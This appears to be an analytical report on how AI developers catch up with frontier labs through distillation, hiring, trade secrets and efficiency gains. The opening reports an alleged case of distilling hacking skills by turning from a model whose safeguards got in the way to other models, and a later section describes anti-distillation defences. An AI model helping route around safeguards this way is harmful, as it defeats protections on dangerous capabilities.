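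CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports Anthropic's claim that Z.ai distilled hacking skills from American models while developing GLM-5.3. Z.ai allegedly tried Fable 5, but its safeguards spoiled the results, so Z.ai turned to an older Claude model and one from another laboratory. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's own comparison. If Anthropic is right, a follower can get around one model's safeguards by distilling another, so safeguards protect a skill only when every capable model has them. However, Z.ai may have got much of GLM-5.3's ability from its own training.

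### Do defences work?

Leading companies first tried hiding their models' reasoning. OpenAI has done so since o1. Google initially showed Gemini's reasoning but later began hiding it, and Lambert thinks this was probably for the same reason. Hiding the reasoning makes distillation harder, but Anthropic and OpenAI say distillers then concentrated on extracting it.

Restricting access to a model protects it better, but reduces sales. Anthropic said that the campaigns it found all targeted models on general sale rather than Mythos, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Lambert doubts that any leading laboratory will stop selling its best models to software developers, and the more customers a company has, the harder it is to identify the distillers.

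A company can also alter its outputs to make them less useful for training a student model while keeping them useful to customers. In February, Anthropic said it was developing safeguards of this kind. This is difficult because honest customers and distillers both want clear, correct answers. A mild version is to show a summary instead of the full reasoning, which makes little difference to customers unless they need to check each step.

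The only figures on how well defences work come from Anthropic. In October it said that the extraction of reasoning on its platform had fallen to between a tenth and a hundredth of its previous level after it introduced a new classifier to detect distillation. It also said that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours, and that the filters wrongly blocked fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, though some developers had to update their software. Anthropic expects distillers to adapt and says it hasn't yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to defeat the new defences.

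Distillation can fall on one platform without falling overall. IBTimes UK reports that the restrictions pushed Chinese laboratories towards OpenAI, whose defences they considered weaker. That claim is as poorly documented as the rest of the Astra story, but it is consistent with what Anthropic says about Z.ai's search for a model that was easier to distil. If followers can still learn from a slightly older model or another company's, better defences at one laboratory would delay them by however far that model lags behind the protected one.

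Anthropic's stronger defences have not yet had a visible effect on followers' results. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in November, after Anthropic had strengthened them, and by Raschka's count it was closer to the frontier at release than K3 had been. But Moonshot may have collected much of its training data before the defences were strengthened, so models that followers begin training in 2027 will be a better test.

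## How much know-how moves with staff?

A researcher who joins a rival brings unpublished knowledge. Companies trying to copy o1 did not know whether OpenAI had used a tree search, which one former member of the o1 team could have told them. Hu et al. and Tang et al. had to find by trial and error which settings kept their training runs stable.

An experienced hire could save a follower a lot of compute. Anson Ho of Epoch AI writes that AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, and the hire can tell the follower which ones to skip. But MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so whatever they have learned from the leaders hasn't let them avoid that spending.

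Running a large training job also takes practice. Chips fail, the model's error suddenly jumps, and someone has to decide whether to wait, change a setting or restart from a saved copy. Cottier estimated that a team copying GPT-3 needed at least two years of this experience combined. Some of it is specific to one employer, because an engineer who has trained models on Google's own chips and software has to relearn part of the job on Nvidia's.

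Keeping papers secret may encourage researchers to leave. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, describes a six-month embargo that DeepMind placed on some generative AI papers to keep competitors from benefiting. Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff, found that DeepMind's position in the job market worsened at about the same time. If the embargo did drive researchers away, competitors could learn less from DeepMind's papers but more by hiring its former staff.

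### Who goes where

Two companies, SignalFire and Zeki, produced most of the figures on staff movement. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, measured retention by checking whether people hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still at the same company two years later, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Zeki used public information to follow 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies.

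| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Arrivals per departure (Zeki) | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 12 in spring 2023, about 2 in summer 2026 | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 | 97% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 in 2025 | Not given |

The ratio of arrivals to departures depends as much on growth as on loyalty. If Anthropic grew at its usual rate in 2025, 22 arrivals per departure means that departures equaled about 7% of its January headcount. A company that lost the same 7% but grew by only 27% would have fewer than five arrivals per departure.

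SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the reverse. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost 11 to one in Anthropic's favour. SignalFire says some of this was to be expected, since Anthropic was a fashionable start-up and DeepMind had a larger team of long-serving staff. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) adds that retention is hard to judge at companies as young as Anthropic and OpenAI.

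Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. They included Noam Shazeer, who had co-led Gemini and went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold and went to Anthropic. That August, Anthropic and OpenAI were about five points ahead of Google on ECI, and Meta was two points behind it. So at least 39% of those who left took whatever they knew about training models to a company that was ahead of Google, rather than to a follower.

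The number of specialists in language and multimodal models at DeepMind probably rose, although Nolan reports a net loss because they made up 19.2% of leavers and only 15.6% of joiners. DeepMind was hiring about two people for each one who left, so it hired about 31 such specialists for every 19 it lost. Their share of the staff may have fallen.

### Meta's recruits

Meta made the most direct attempt to catch up by hiring. In the summer of 2025, Mark Zuckerberg personally made offers to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Apple, according to the news site OODA Loop. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match them, saying it would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached. In August, WIRED reported that two of Meta's recruits had gone back to OpenAI after less than a month.

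The new team's first model cut Meta's lag by about two months, but by July 2026 Meta was almost seven months behind again. A year after hiring people with first-hand experience of the leaders' methods, Meta had still not reached the frontier, despite having one of the largest budgets in the industry. The hiring may still have helped, since Meta might have fallen further behind without it.

### Companies founded by former staff

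Founders take more know-how with them than a single recruit does, because they often leave as a group that has already worked together. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in early 2021, and some of them had worked on GPT-3. Three researchers from DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in France in April 2023. Elon Musk started xAI the same year with engineers from DeepMind, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, announced Thinking Machines in February 2025.

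Anthropic released its first Claude model about two years after its founding and took another year to overtake GPT-4 with Claude 3 Opus. xAI took about two years to catch up with the best models. Mistral was quicker, releasing Mistral Large after ten months and claiming that only GPT-4 was better among models that developers could buy access to. But GPT-4 was almost a year old by then, and the best models had hardly improved since its release.

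Thinking Machines had raised about $2 billion but had not released a model of its own when several senior staff left in January 2026, some of them to rejoin OpenAI. Fortune (2026) took their departure as a sign that new laboratories struggle to compete with established ones. Other start-ups gave up in 2024, when Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, which a DeepMind co-founder had started, and Amazon hired the founders of Adept, which had roots at OpenAI and Google. Looking only at successful founders therefore overstates how far know-how alone can take a new laboratory.

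More such companies are starting up. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, raised $1.1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence in 2026. In August, Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, who co-wrote the original distillation paper, left Google with two colleagues to start Discovery Loop. It is too early to tell from either company how quickly founders catch up.

### Non-compete agreements

Employers in many places can require staff to sign a non-compete agreement, a promise not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving. These agreements are void under an 1872 rule in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, so an engineer can leave OpenAI and start at Anthropic immediately.

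The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that California's refusal to enforce non-competes helps explain why Silicon Valley outgrew the older cluster of computer companies around Boston, since Massachusetts enforced them. When an engineer changes jobs, the new employer gains some of the old one's secrets. Every company would like to hire freely while keeping its own people, so none would give up non-competes voluntarily. California law takes that choice away, so knowledge spreads and the region gains, even though each company sometimes loses.

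Economists have tested the first step of this argument. Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006) found that college-educated men in Silicon Valley's computer industry changed jobs more often than those in computer clusters in other states. Rates elsewhere in California were similar to Silicon Valley's, which points to state law rather than local culture. But outside the computer industry, Californians were no more mobile than other Americans, so the law can't be the only cause. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009) found that inventors in Michigan, especially those with narrow technical skills, moved less after the state, apparently by accident, began enforcing non-competes in 1985. Both studies measure how often people move, not how much sooner a competitor catches up as a result.

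Elsewhere, employers can slow the transfer of know-how. Chinese law allows non-competes of up to two years if the employer pays compensation. British courts enforce reasonable ones, and Business Insider reported in 2025 that DeepMind was paying some staff in Britain not to work for competitors for up to a year. Followers are four to six months behind, so by the time someone starts work after a year's wait, other companies have probably matched the models he or she worked on, although general skill in running large projects lasts longer.

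### Eight employees and 2,000 pages

Trade-secret law applies in California too. In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, claiming that OpenAI had poached xAI employees to get source code and other secrets. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 because xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at about the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI itself. xAI amended its complaint, and Lin dismissed it for good in June. She held that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). xAI has also sued one of its former engineers, Xuechen Li, who denies wrongdoing.

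The ruling leaves companies a lot of leeway, since an engineer can easily reveal which approaches failed when describing past work. Copying files leaves records that a court can examine, but a remark in a meeting usually doesn't. Court cases therefore provide much more evidence about stolen documents than about the know-how people carry in their heads.

Starting in May 2022, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* lists the subjects: Google's AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a custom network card. The files were about the machines that train models, not the design of any model. While still at Google, Ding founded a company in China, Zhisuan, and one of its documents said of Google's ten-thousand-chip system that "we just need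 to replicate and upgrade it", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. In that ruling Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. But at the sentencing on 1 September he called it systematic and brazen, and gave Ding one day less than 12 months in prison.

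Ding has appealed his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department has appealed to reinstate the espionage counts, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three firms linked to it. MiraclePlus denies having invested in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets. A week after the sanctions, the ministry proposed penalties for foreign companies that infringe Chinese trade secrets, according to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026).

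Zhisuan is not among the Chinese developers near the frontier, so the case is weak evidence that theft has shortened anyone's lag. It does suggest that Ding thought investors would pay for knowledge of how to make thousands of chips work together.

### DeepSeek's home-grown authors

DeepSeek caught up with o1-preview while hiring few people, if any, from the leading American laboratories. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) uses OpenAlex, a database of research publications, to trace the people who wrote the company's first five papers. It gives affiliations for 201 of them. Of these, 111, or 55%, had only been at Chinese institutions. Only 49 had ever had an American affiliation, and 31 of those had it for one year. The list of American institutions includes Google once and doesn't include OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta.

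The list also includes a children's hospital in Boston, a cancer centre in Houston and the drug company Pfizer, so OpenAlex has probably confused some DeepSeek authors with other people of the same name. It also shows DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, moving back and forth between China and the United States, although he is known to have studied and built his career in China. Such mistakes tend to add foreign affiliations, so the true share of purely Chinese careers may be higher than 55%. But OpenAlex takes affiliations from publications, so it would miss someone who worked at OpenAI without publishing anything.

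A June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution covers 356 authors and seven papers. The share with purely Chinese careers is almost unchanged, at 53.5%. But among the 31 people credited on every paper, the number with purely Chinese careers fell from 14 to 10 in a year. The 31 people are almost certainly the same in both counts, since anyone credited on all seven papers was also credited on the first five. A few may have gone abroad, but the change more likely reflects corrections and new errors in the database.

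Zegart and Johnston are more worried about the authors who spent time in the United States, because most of them went back to China. Those authors were also the most accomplished, averaging about twice as many citations as DeepSeek's authors as a whole. But most of their American affiliations were with universities. Someone who earns a doctorate in Texas or California learns how to do research, but not how OpenAI trains its models.

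DeepSeek may also be unusual. Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, did research at Google and Meta while earning his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon. ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui from Google in 2025 to lead its research on AI models, and Tencent hired Yao Shunyu from OpenAI. Know-how also moves between followers. Luo Fuli, one of DeepSeek's 31 constant authors, later joined Xiaomi to lead its work on the MiMo models.

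### Does hiring shorten the lag?

Ho doubts that hiring closes much of the gap for followers with far less compute. Some people move from leaders to followers, for example from OpenAI to Mistral, but others go the other way, and the leaders can usually pay more. He estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs. He concludes that hiring from leaders can't make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute, but this is a judgement, and he does not measure how much any hire has shortened a lag.

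It would be difficult to measure how much know-how moves with staff, because success also attracts staff. DeepMind employees told Nolan that frustration with Google's place in the race was one reason people were leaving, so falling behind can be a cause of departures as well as a result. The timing doesn't show which is the cause, because DeepMind's ratio of arrivals to departures fell sharply between 2023 and 2026, yet Google took the lead on ECI twice in 2025.

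In mid-August 2026, Meta's and DeepSeek's best models had the same ECI score, 155.2. Meta had spent a year recruiting from the leading laboratories, while hardly any of DeepSeek's authors had a recorded link to one. A follower can evidently get as far as Meta did without hiring many people from the leaders. This doesn't show that hiring has no effect, because the two companies differ in too many other ways, and DeepSeek may have learned from American models' outputs instead.

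## How much less computing does a follower need?

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI's advantage was even larger. A developer with so few chips can match a leader's model only by getting the same result from far fewer operations. It usually can after a while, because the compute needed to reach a given capability falls every year. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, gives estimates of this yearly decline that range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60. At those rates, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute could match the leader's model after a wait of between seven months and two years.

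### Effective compute

Researchers often treat better methods as if they were extra chips:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is measured against an older method, whose efficiency is set at 1. If a new method reaches the same capability with a third of the operations, its efficiency is 3, and 10²⁵ operations with it count as 3 × 10²⁵ operations of effective compute. The term "algorithmic" is used loosely, since it also covers gains from better training data. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the growth of effective compute at about tenfold a year. Each year, chip performance per dollar grows 1.5-fold, spending on chips grows 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency triples. Together these give a factor of 11.25, which the paper rounds down.

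Catch-up algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a level of performance that someone has already reached. Researchers can measure it using only release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute. Progress at the frontier is how much better the best models would become if nobody used more compute. It is hard to measure because it depends on training runs that never happened, such as a huge model built in 2012 with the methods of 2012. Researchers have to train small models with the old methods and extrapolate.

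Catch-up is probably faster than progress at the frontier. A follower knows that the leader's level is attainable, may have learned something about how the leader reached it, and can train on the leader's outputs. The first model to reach a level may also have used more compute than it needed. However, if extra compute brings diminishing gains at the frontier, a better method there could improve a model as much as an enormous amount of extra compute would.

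The gains from distillation are hard to express as effective compute. Suppose nobody has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. Distillation can produce a model about as good as the best of these with fewer operations, but using the full 10²⁵ on a distilled model won't make it much better than its teacher. Anson Ho makes this point in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Savings from distillation therefore help a follower catch up, but they are a poor guide to how fast the frontier can move.

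### Three times a year, or six?

The most widely quoted rate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected over 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on WikiText and Penn Treebank, two standard tests of next-word prediction. They found that the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval from five to 14 months. This is a 2.8-fold fall each year, which people usually round to 3.

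This estimate covers only pre-training, and it is less certain than the interval suggests. Epoch AI reports that a later calculation with updated data gave a range of 1.5 to 64 times a year. The method also assumes that all developers are equally efficient at any given time, so it leaves out any difference in efficiency between leaders and followers. Parker Whitfill, another researcher, pointed out that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and Ho accepts that the true rate might be up to nine times slower.

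Ho and colleagues took another approach in 2025, in the paper that introduced the method behind ECI. They related a model's capability C to its training compute F:

C = k ln F + b

Here k is how much capability a developer gains from more compute with the same recipe, and b is the quality of the recipe. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with four sizes trained in much the same way, and averages 0.168. Estimates of b for other models rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable ones. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

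The estimate of k is based on only twelve models, so it depends heavily on which Llama models are used. Llama 2 alone gives 4 times a year and Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the full range is from 1 to 50. Tracking the most efficient models instead of the most capable raises the central estimate to 9. Ho and colleagues left out models they knew to be distilled, so their estimate is closer to a measure of progress at the frontier than of how much computing a follower can save.

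### Where the 60 comes from

In December 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published a much higher estimate by Aaron Scher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025.

Scher set thresholds at every five points on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which averaged ten benchmarks at the time. For each threshold, he picked the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model had, and fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute over time.

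| Threshold | Record-setting models | Period | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | March 2023 to August 2025 | 16 times |
| 10 | 3 | March 2023 to April 2024 | 70 times |
| 15 | 6 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 11 times |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 9 times |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210 times |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 17 times |
| 35 | 5 | January to September 2025 | 26 times |
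| 40 | 6 | January to September 2025 | 16 times |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000 times |
| 50 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 2 times |
| 55 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 11 times |
| 60 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 6 times |

The median of these rates is 16. Scher also averaged their logarithms, using weights he chose and giving the top three thresholds no weight. This gave a rate of 57, which he rounds to 60. Most of the difference between 16 and 57 comes from the threshold of 45. Without it, the same weighted average is about 25.

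Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach 45, a week before Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so with much less compute. Methods can't have improved that much in a week. xAI had used far more compute than 45 required, as Scher acknowledges. But the line for 45 is still very steep without Grok 3, at over 3,000 times a year, so other models must also be making it steep.

Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote the ECI paper, suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B caused the high rates. When Scher repeated the analysis without them, the weighted average fell only to 44 and the median stayed at 16, so Shah withdrew the objection. He then noticed that much of the slope of the line for 25 comes from its other end, where EXAONE 4.0, a model with only 1.2 billion parameters, scored surprisingly well. Because the method always picks the model with the least compute, one wrong compute figure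 can set a record. An early version of the analysis gave 200 times a year, before Scher corrected the entries for a few such models.

Shah would prefer two rates, one for catching up with models like Grok and Llama and another for GPT, Claude and Gemini. That makes sense, because matching a wasteful leader is much easier than matching an efficient one. Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 with about 1% of the compute, which implies a rate of several thousand times a year. Nobody would expect that rate against an efficient leader. But developers seldom disclose the compute used for their best closed models, so there is too little data to calculate the second rate.

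### What inflates the estimate?

Newer models may also score well because their developers trained them to do well on the tests. Scher's index makes this problem worse because it gives heavy weight to recent benchmarks and to tasks that use software tools. Hardly anyone trained a model for such tasks in 2023, so GPT-4 scores low on them. A small model from 2025 can therefore outscore it without being better at the things GPT-4 was built for.

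Reasoning models shift some of their computing from training to later use. To check his result, Scher compared two models from Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, scored higher with 7.8 × 10²³, which is equivalent to the training computation falling by a factor of about 47 per year. But the newer model wrote around 60 million tokens to complete the index's tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older one. Scher estimates that running the tests cost about $38 with the newer model and $3.40 with the older. He thinks this matters little if the question is whether a model can do a task at all. Shah disagrees, because the cost of running a model matters for work with economic value.

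Distillation also makes the fall in compute look larger, because analysts usually count only the student's training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher, but it could not have been made without the teacher. Scher sees no reason to exclude such models from a study of catching up, since followers will use existing models if they can. He is right about followers who have access to a good teacher. Ho roughly estimates that distillation reduces the compute they need several-fold, and a rate of decline that includes this reduction would be too high for a follower that loses access.

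Prices suggest a lower rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the cost of running an open-weight model with a given score on GPQA Diamond fell by a factor of 3.2 a year (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8), after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. This measures the cost of using models, not of training them, and Scher treats such figures as weak evidence against his higher rates.

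Overall, Scher expects catch-up of about 20 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Ho's best guess for progress in training, including post-training, is 10 times a year, with an interval from 2 to 50. Shah thinks 3 times a year is too low for catch-up, though he believes Scher's method overestimates the rate. A rate of 10 to 20 times a year is therefore a reasonable but very uncertain guess for followers.

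Scher and Shah also forecast how few training operations a model would need to score 65 on the Artificial Analysis index within a year. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had scored 65.9 in September 2025 after 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Scher predicted about 1.9 × 10²³, and Shah predicted 3 × 10²³, about 13 times fewer than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp used. The year is over, but Artificial Analysis has since made its index much harder, so checking the forecasts would require scores on the old version.

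### Gains that need scale

If the efficiency gains are real, researchers should be able to name the inventions behind them. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to do this for 2012 to 2023, a period over which the WikiText study's rate implies a 22,000-fold gain. They trained small language models and removed improvements one at a time to measure how much more compute each model then needed.

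Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. Together they made a modern model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network that was standard before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding published estimates for untested improvements, such as better data, raises the total to about 76, still far short of 22,000.

The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, explains much of the shortfall because its advantage grows with compute. To reach an easy target in the experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer, and for a harder target it needed 29 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023:

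| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| From LSTM to early Transformer | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 times |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times |
| Total | About 3,360 times |

The second row refers to a 2022 correction by DeepMind researchers, who found that training data should grow as fast as model size. Developers had been following advice to spend extra compute mainly on larger models. This mistake also wastes more compute at larger scales. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes make up 88% of the total.

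An invention whose advantage grows with compute helps a leader more than a follower. According to Ho's essay, the Transformer's advantage in the experiments was about 6 at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplied the advantage by about 2.6. If the next big invention behaves the same way, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute will gain about 2.6 times less from it. That developer is also less likely to discover the invention, because it could look unremarkable in a small test.

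The evidence for such large gains is weak. The largest experiments used around 10¹⁸ operations, so the result for 2023 is a long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues say LSTMs might have done better with more tuning. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts the Transformer's gain at large scale at only 10 to 50 times. Today's followers all have the Transformer, so it matters more to them whether newer methods also need scale. Reasoning training needed it in DeepSeek's early experiments, where the smallest models barely improved.

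Better data may account for much of the remaining progress. If efficiency grew 10 times a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be a million times as efficient as OpenAI's GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two designs are fairly similar. Ho cites the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most of the gain came from replacing raw web pages with filtered and synthetic text aimed at the skills developers want. This would help followers, because they can buy data or generate it with someone else's model. Better data may also help at any scale, although Ho notes that its benefits could depend on scale too.

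### Do leaders have a secret sauce?

A leader might also stay ahead through unpublished techniques that get more out of each operation. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for this in 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, adjusted for guessing, and fitted this equation:

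ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

Here y is a model's score, so the left side is the logarithm of its odds of answering correctly. The period term captures progress that all developers share, the developer term captures one company's usual advantage, and the remainder is specific to a single model. The fitted β is 0.79, so ten times more compute adds 0.79 to the log odds. Dividing any other effect by β and raising 10 to the result converts that effect into a multiple of compute. For example, DeepSeek's effect of 0.28 means that a small developer would need 2.3 times as much compute to get the same score.

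Shared progress made compute 7.5 times as effective between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024. Measured between the midpoints of the two periods, that is a gain of about 3.5 times a year, close to the rate from the WikiText study. Oddly, all of the gain came between the first and second of the three periods.

Mertens and colleagues show that some companies use compute more efficiently than others, but they don't show that the leaders do. They estimate that a small developer would need 60 times as much compute as Microsoft to reach the same performance. But Microsoft has never led on ECI, and it is best known for its small Phi models, which were trained largely on synthetic text. Mertens and colleagues count the use of a teacher model as part of a company's secret sauce, so a high efficiency may partly reflect help from a larger model.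 The estimate for OpenAI is about 10 times, but it is so imprecise that OpenAI may have no advantage over a small developer.

Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. They compared Llama 2 70B, the best model of their first period, with GPT-4.5, the best of the last. The score rose from 30% to 85%, or 2.5 in log odds. They attribute +2.9 to extra compute, +0.7 to shared progress, +0.3 to the developer and −1.3 to GPT-4.5's own inefficiency.

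That calculation uses outside guesses of compute for the large closed models. It assumes GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, roughly ten times what Epoch AI's estimates imply. With a tenth of the compute, the contribution of scale falls to 2.1, still most of the 2.5. Mertens and colleagues also got similar results without the guesses. A larger limitation is that they left out reasoning models, including o1, which came out before GPT-4.5 and scored higher on ECI. When they added reasoning models, compute mattered less at the frontier, but still more than any other factor.

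Better methods make more difference at lower scores. Among major developers, the compute needed for an adjusted score of 15% fell 50-fold, from Google's Flan UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B. When small developers are included, it fell almost 8,000-fold. These figures probably exaggerate the gain. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by shrinking a larger model and retraining it on the larger model's outputs, and the compute listed for it appears to leave out the larger model's training. The listed compute would cover training on only about 100 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of the number DeepSeek used for V3.

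Efficiency also varies widely within companies. After allowing for compute, date and developer, models in the top tenth used compute at least 41 times as efficiently as those in the bottom tenth. Some of this variation comes from specialisation and some from luck. A follower that releases many models may therefore produce one unusually good model that matches a leader's, even if its average model is no more efficient.

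### Frontier models on a home computer

In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year. The best open-weight models of any size take less time, four to six months, as expected, since a small model has less room for knowledge.

The finding is about running a model, and training such a model can still take a lot of compute. Epoch AI also found that the amount of training data per active parameter in open-weight models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, and that recent models use 20 times as much as DeepMind's 2022 rule recommends. Developers accept the extra training because a smaller model costs less to run. Training a model with 32 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens, the amount Alibaba used for Qwen2.5-72B, takes about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. That is nearly as many as Epoch AI estimates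 for R1, a model twenty times the size. Someone with a good graphics card can therefore run a model with last year's frontier capabilities at home only after a company with thousands of chips has trained it.

### How long does a tenth of the compute take?

The rates above can be turned into a lag. Suppose a leader trains a model with C operations today, and the compute needed to reach the same level falls by a factor of r each year. After t years it is C/rᵗ. A follower that can afford C/10 reaches the level when rᵗ = 10, which gives

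t = ln 10 / ln r

Followers' compute grows as well. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If the follower's compute grows by a factor of g each year, the lag becomes

t = ln 10 / (ln r + ln g)

| Yearly fall in compute (r) | Basis | Lag with fixed compute | Lag if compute grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
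| 3 | WikiText study, 2024 | 25 months | 10 months |
| 6 | ECI paper, 2025 | 15 months | 8 months |
| 10 | Ho's best guess | 12 months | 7 months |
| 16 | Scher's median | 10 months | 6 months |
| 60 | Scher's weighted average | 7 months | 5 months |

The column with fixed compute overstates the lag for most followers, because they keep buying or renting more chips. In the other column, the higher rates give lags close to the measured four to six months. A six-month lag would require r to be 20, which is Scher's overall estimate, and a four-month lag would require 200, the top of his range.

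A more likely explanation for the four-month lag is that the followers used more than a tenth as much compute as the leaders on the models that caught up. The tenfold difference is in companies' total spending on compute, but a follower can put a larger share of its chips into one model. If r is 10, a four-month lag corresponds to a compute disadvantage of less than fourfold, and a six-month lag to one of about sevenfold. The four-month figure also depends on Epoch AI's lenient rule for what counts as catching up.

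If the leader's and follower's compute grow at the same rate, the lag in this model stays constant. That fits the general lags since 2024 and Ho's guess that the difference in compute has stayed about the same. If the leader's compute grows faster, the lag lengthens. For example, if r is 6 and the follower's compute triples each year while the leader's grows fivefold, a lag that starts at about ten months reaches nearly twelve a year later.

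Real progress is less smooth than the formula assumes. Ho and a colleague have estimated that early reasoning training improved results on tests such as GPQA and MATH about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have. On those tests, a follower with a tenth of the compute could catch up with older models by adopting that one method, but it might then wait a long time for another like it. The formula also leaves out the months a follower spends working out a method and running the training. It uses one r for all skills and scales, although Mertens and colleagues found that shared progress was faster in mathematics, at 11 times instead of 7.5. The value of r also depends partly on the leader, since a follower saves less compute if it can't train on the leader's outputs.

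The formula is least accurate for followers with plenty of chips. It predicts no lag for a company with as much compute as the leader, but xAI, which trained some of the largest models in the world, was almost seven months behind in July 2026.

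## How much cheaper is it to imitate than to invent?

A follower that can afford the leader's final training run still has to work out what to run. Developers spend most of their research compute on this, by testing ideas on small models, generating training data and training models that they never release. An imitator can skip some of this work.

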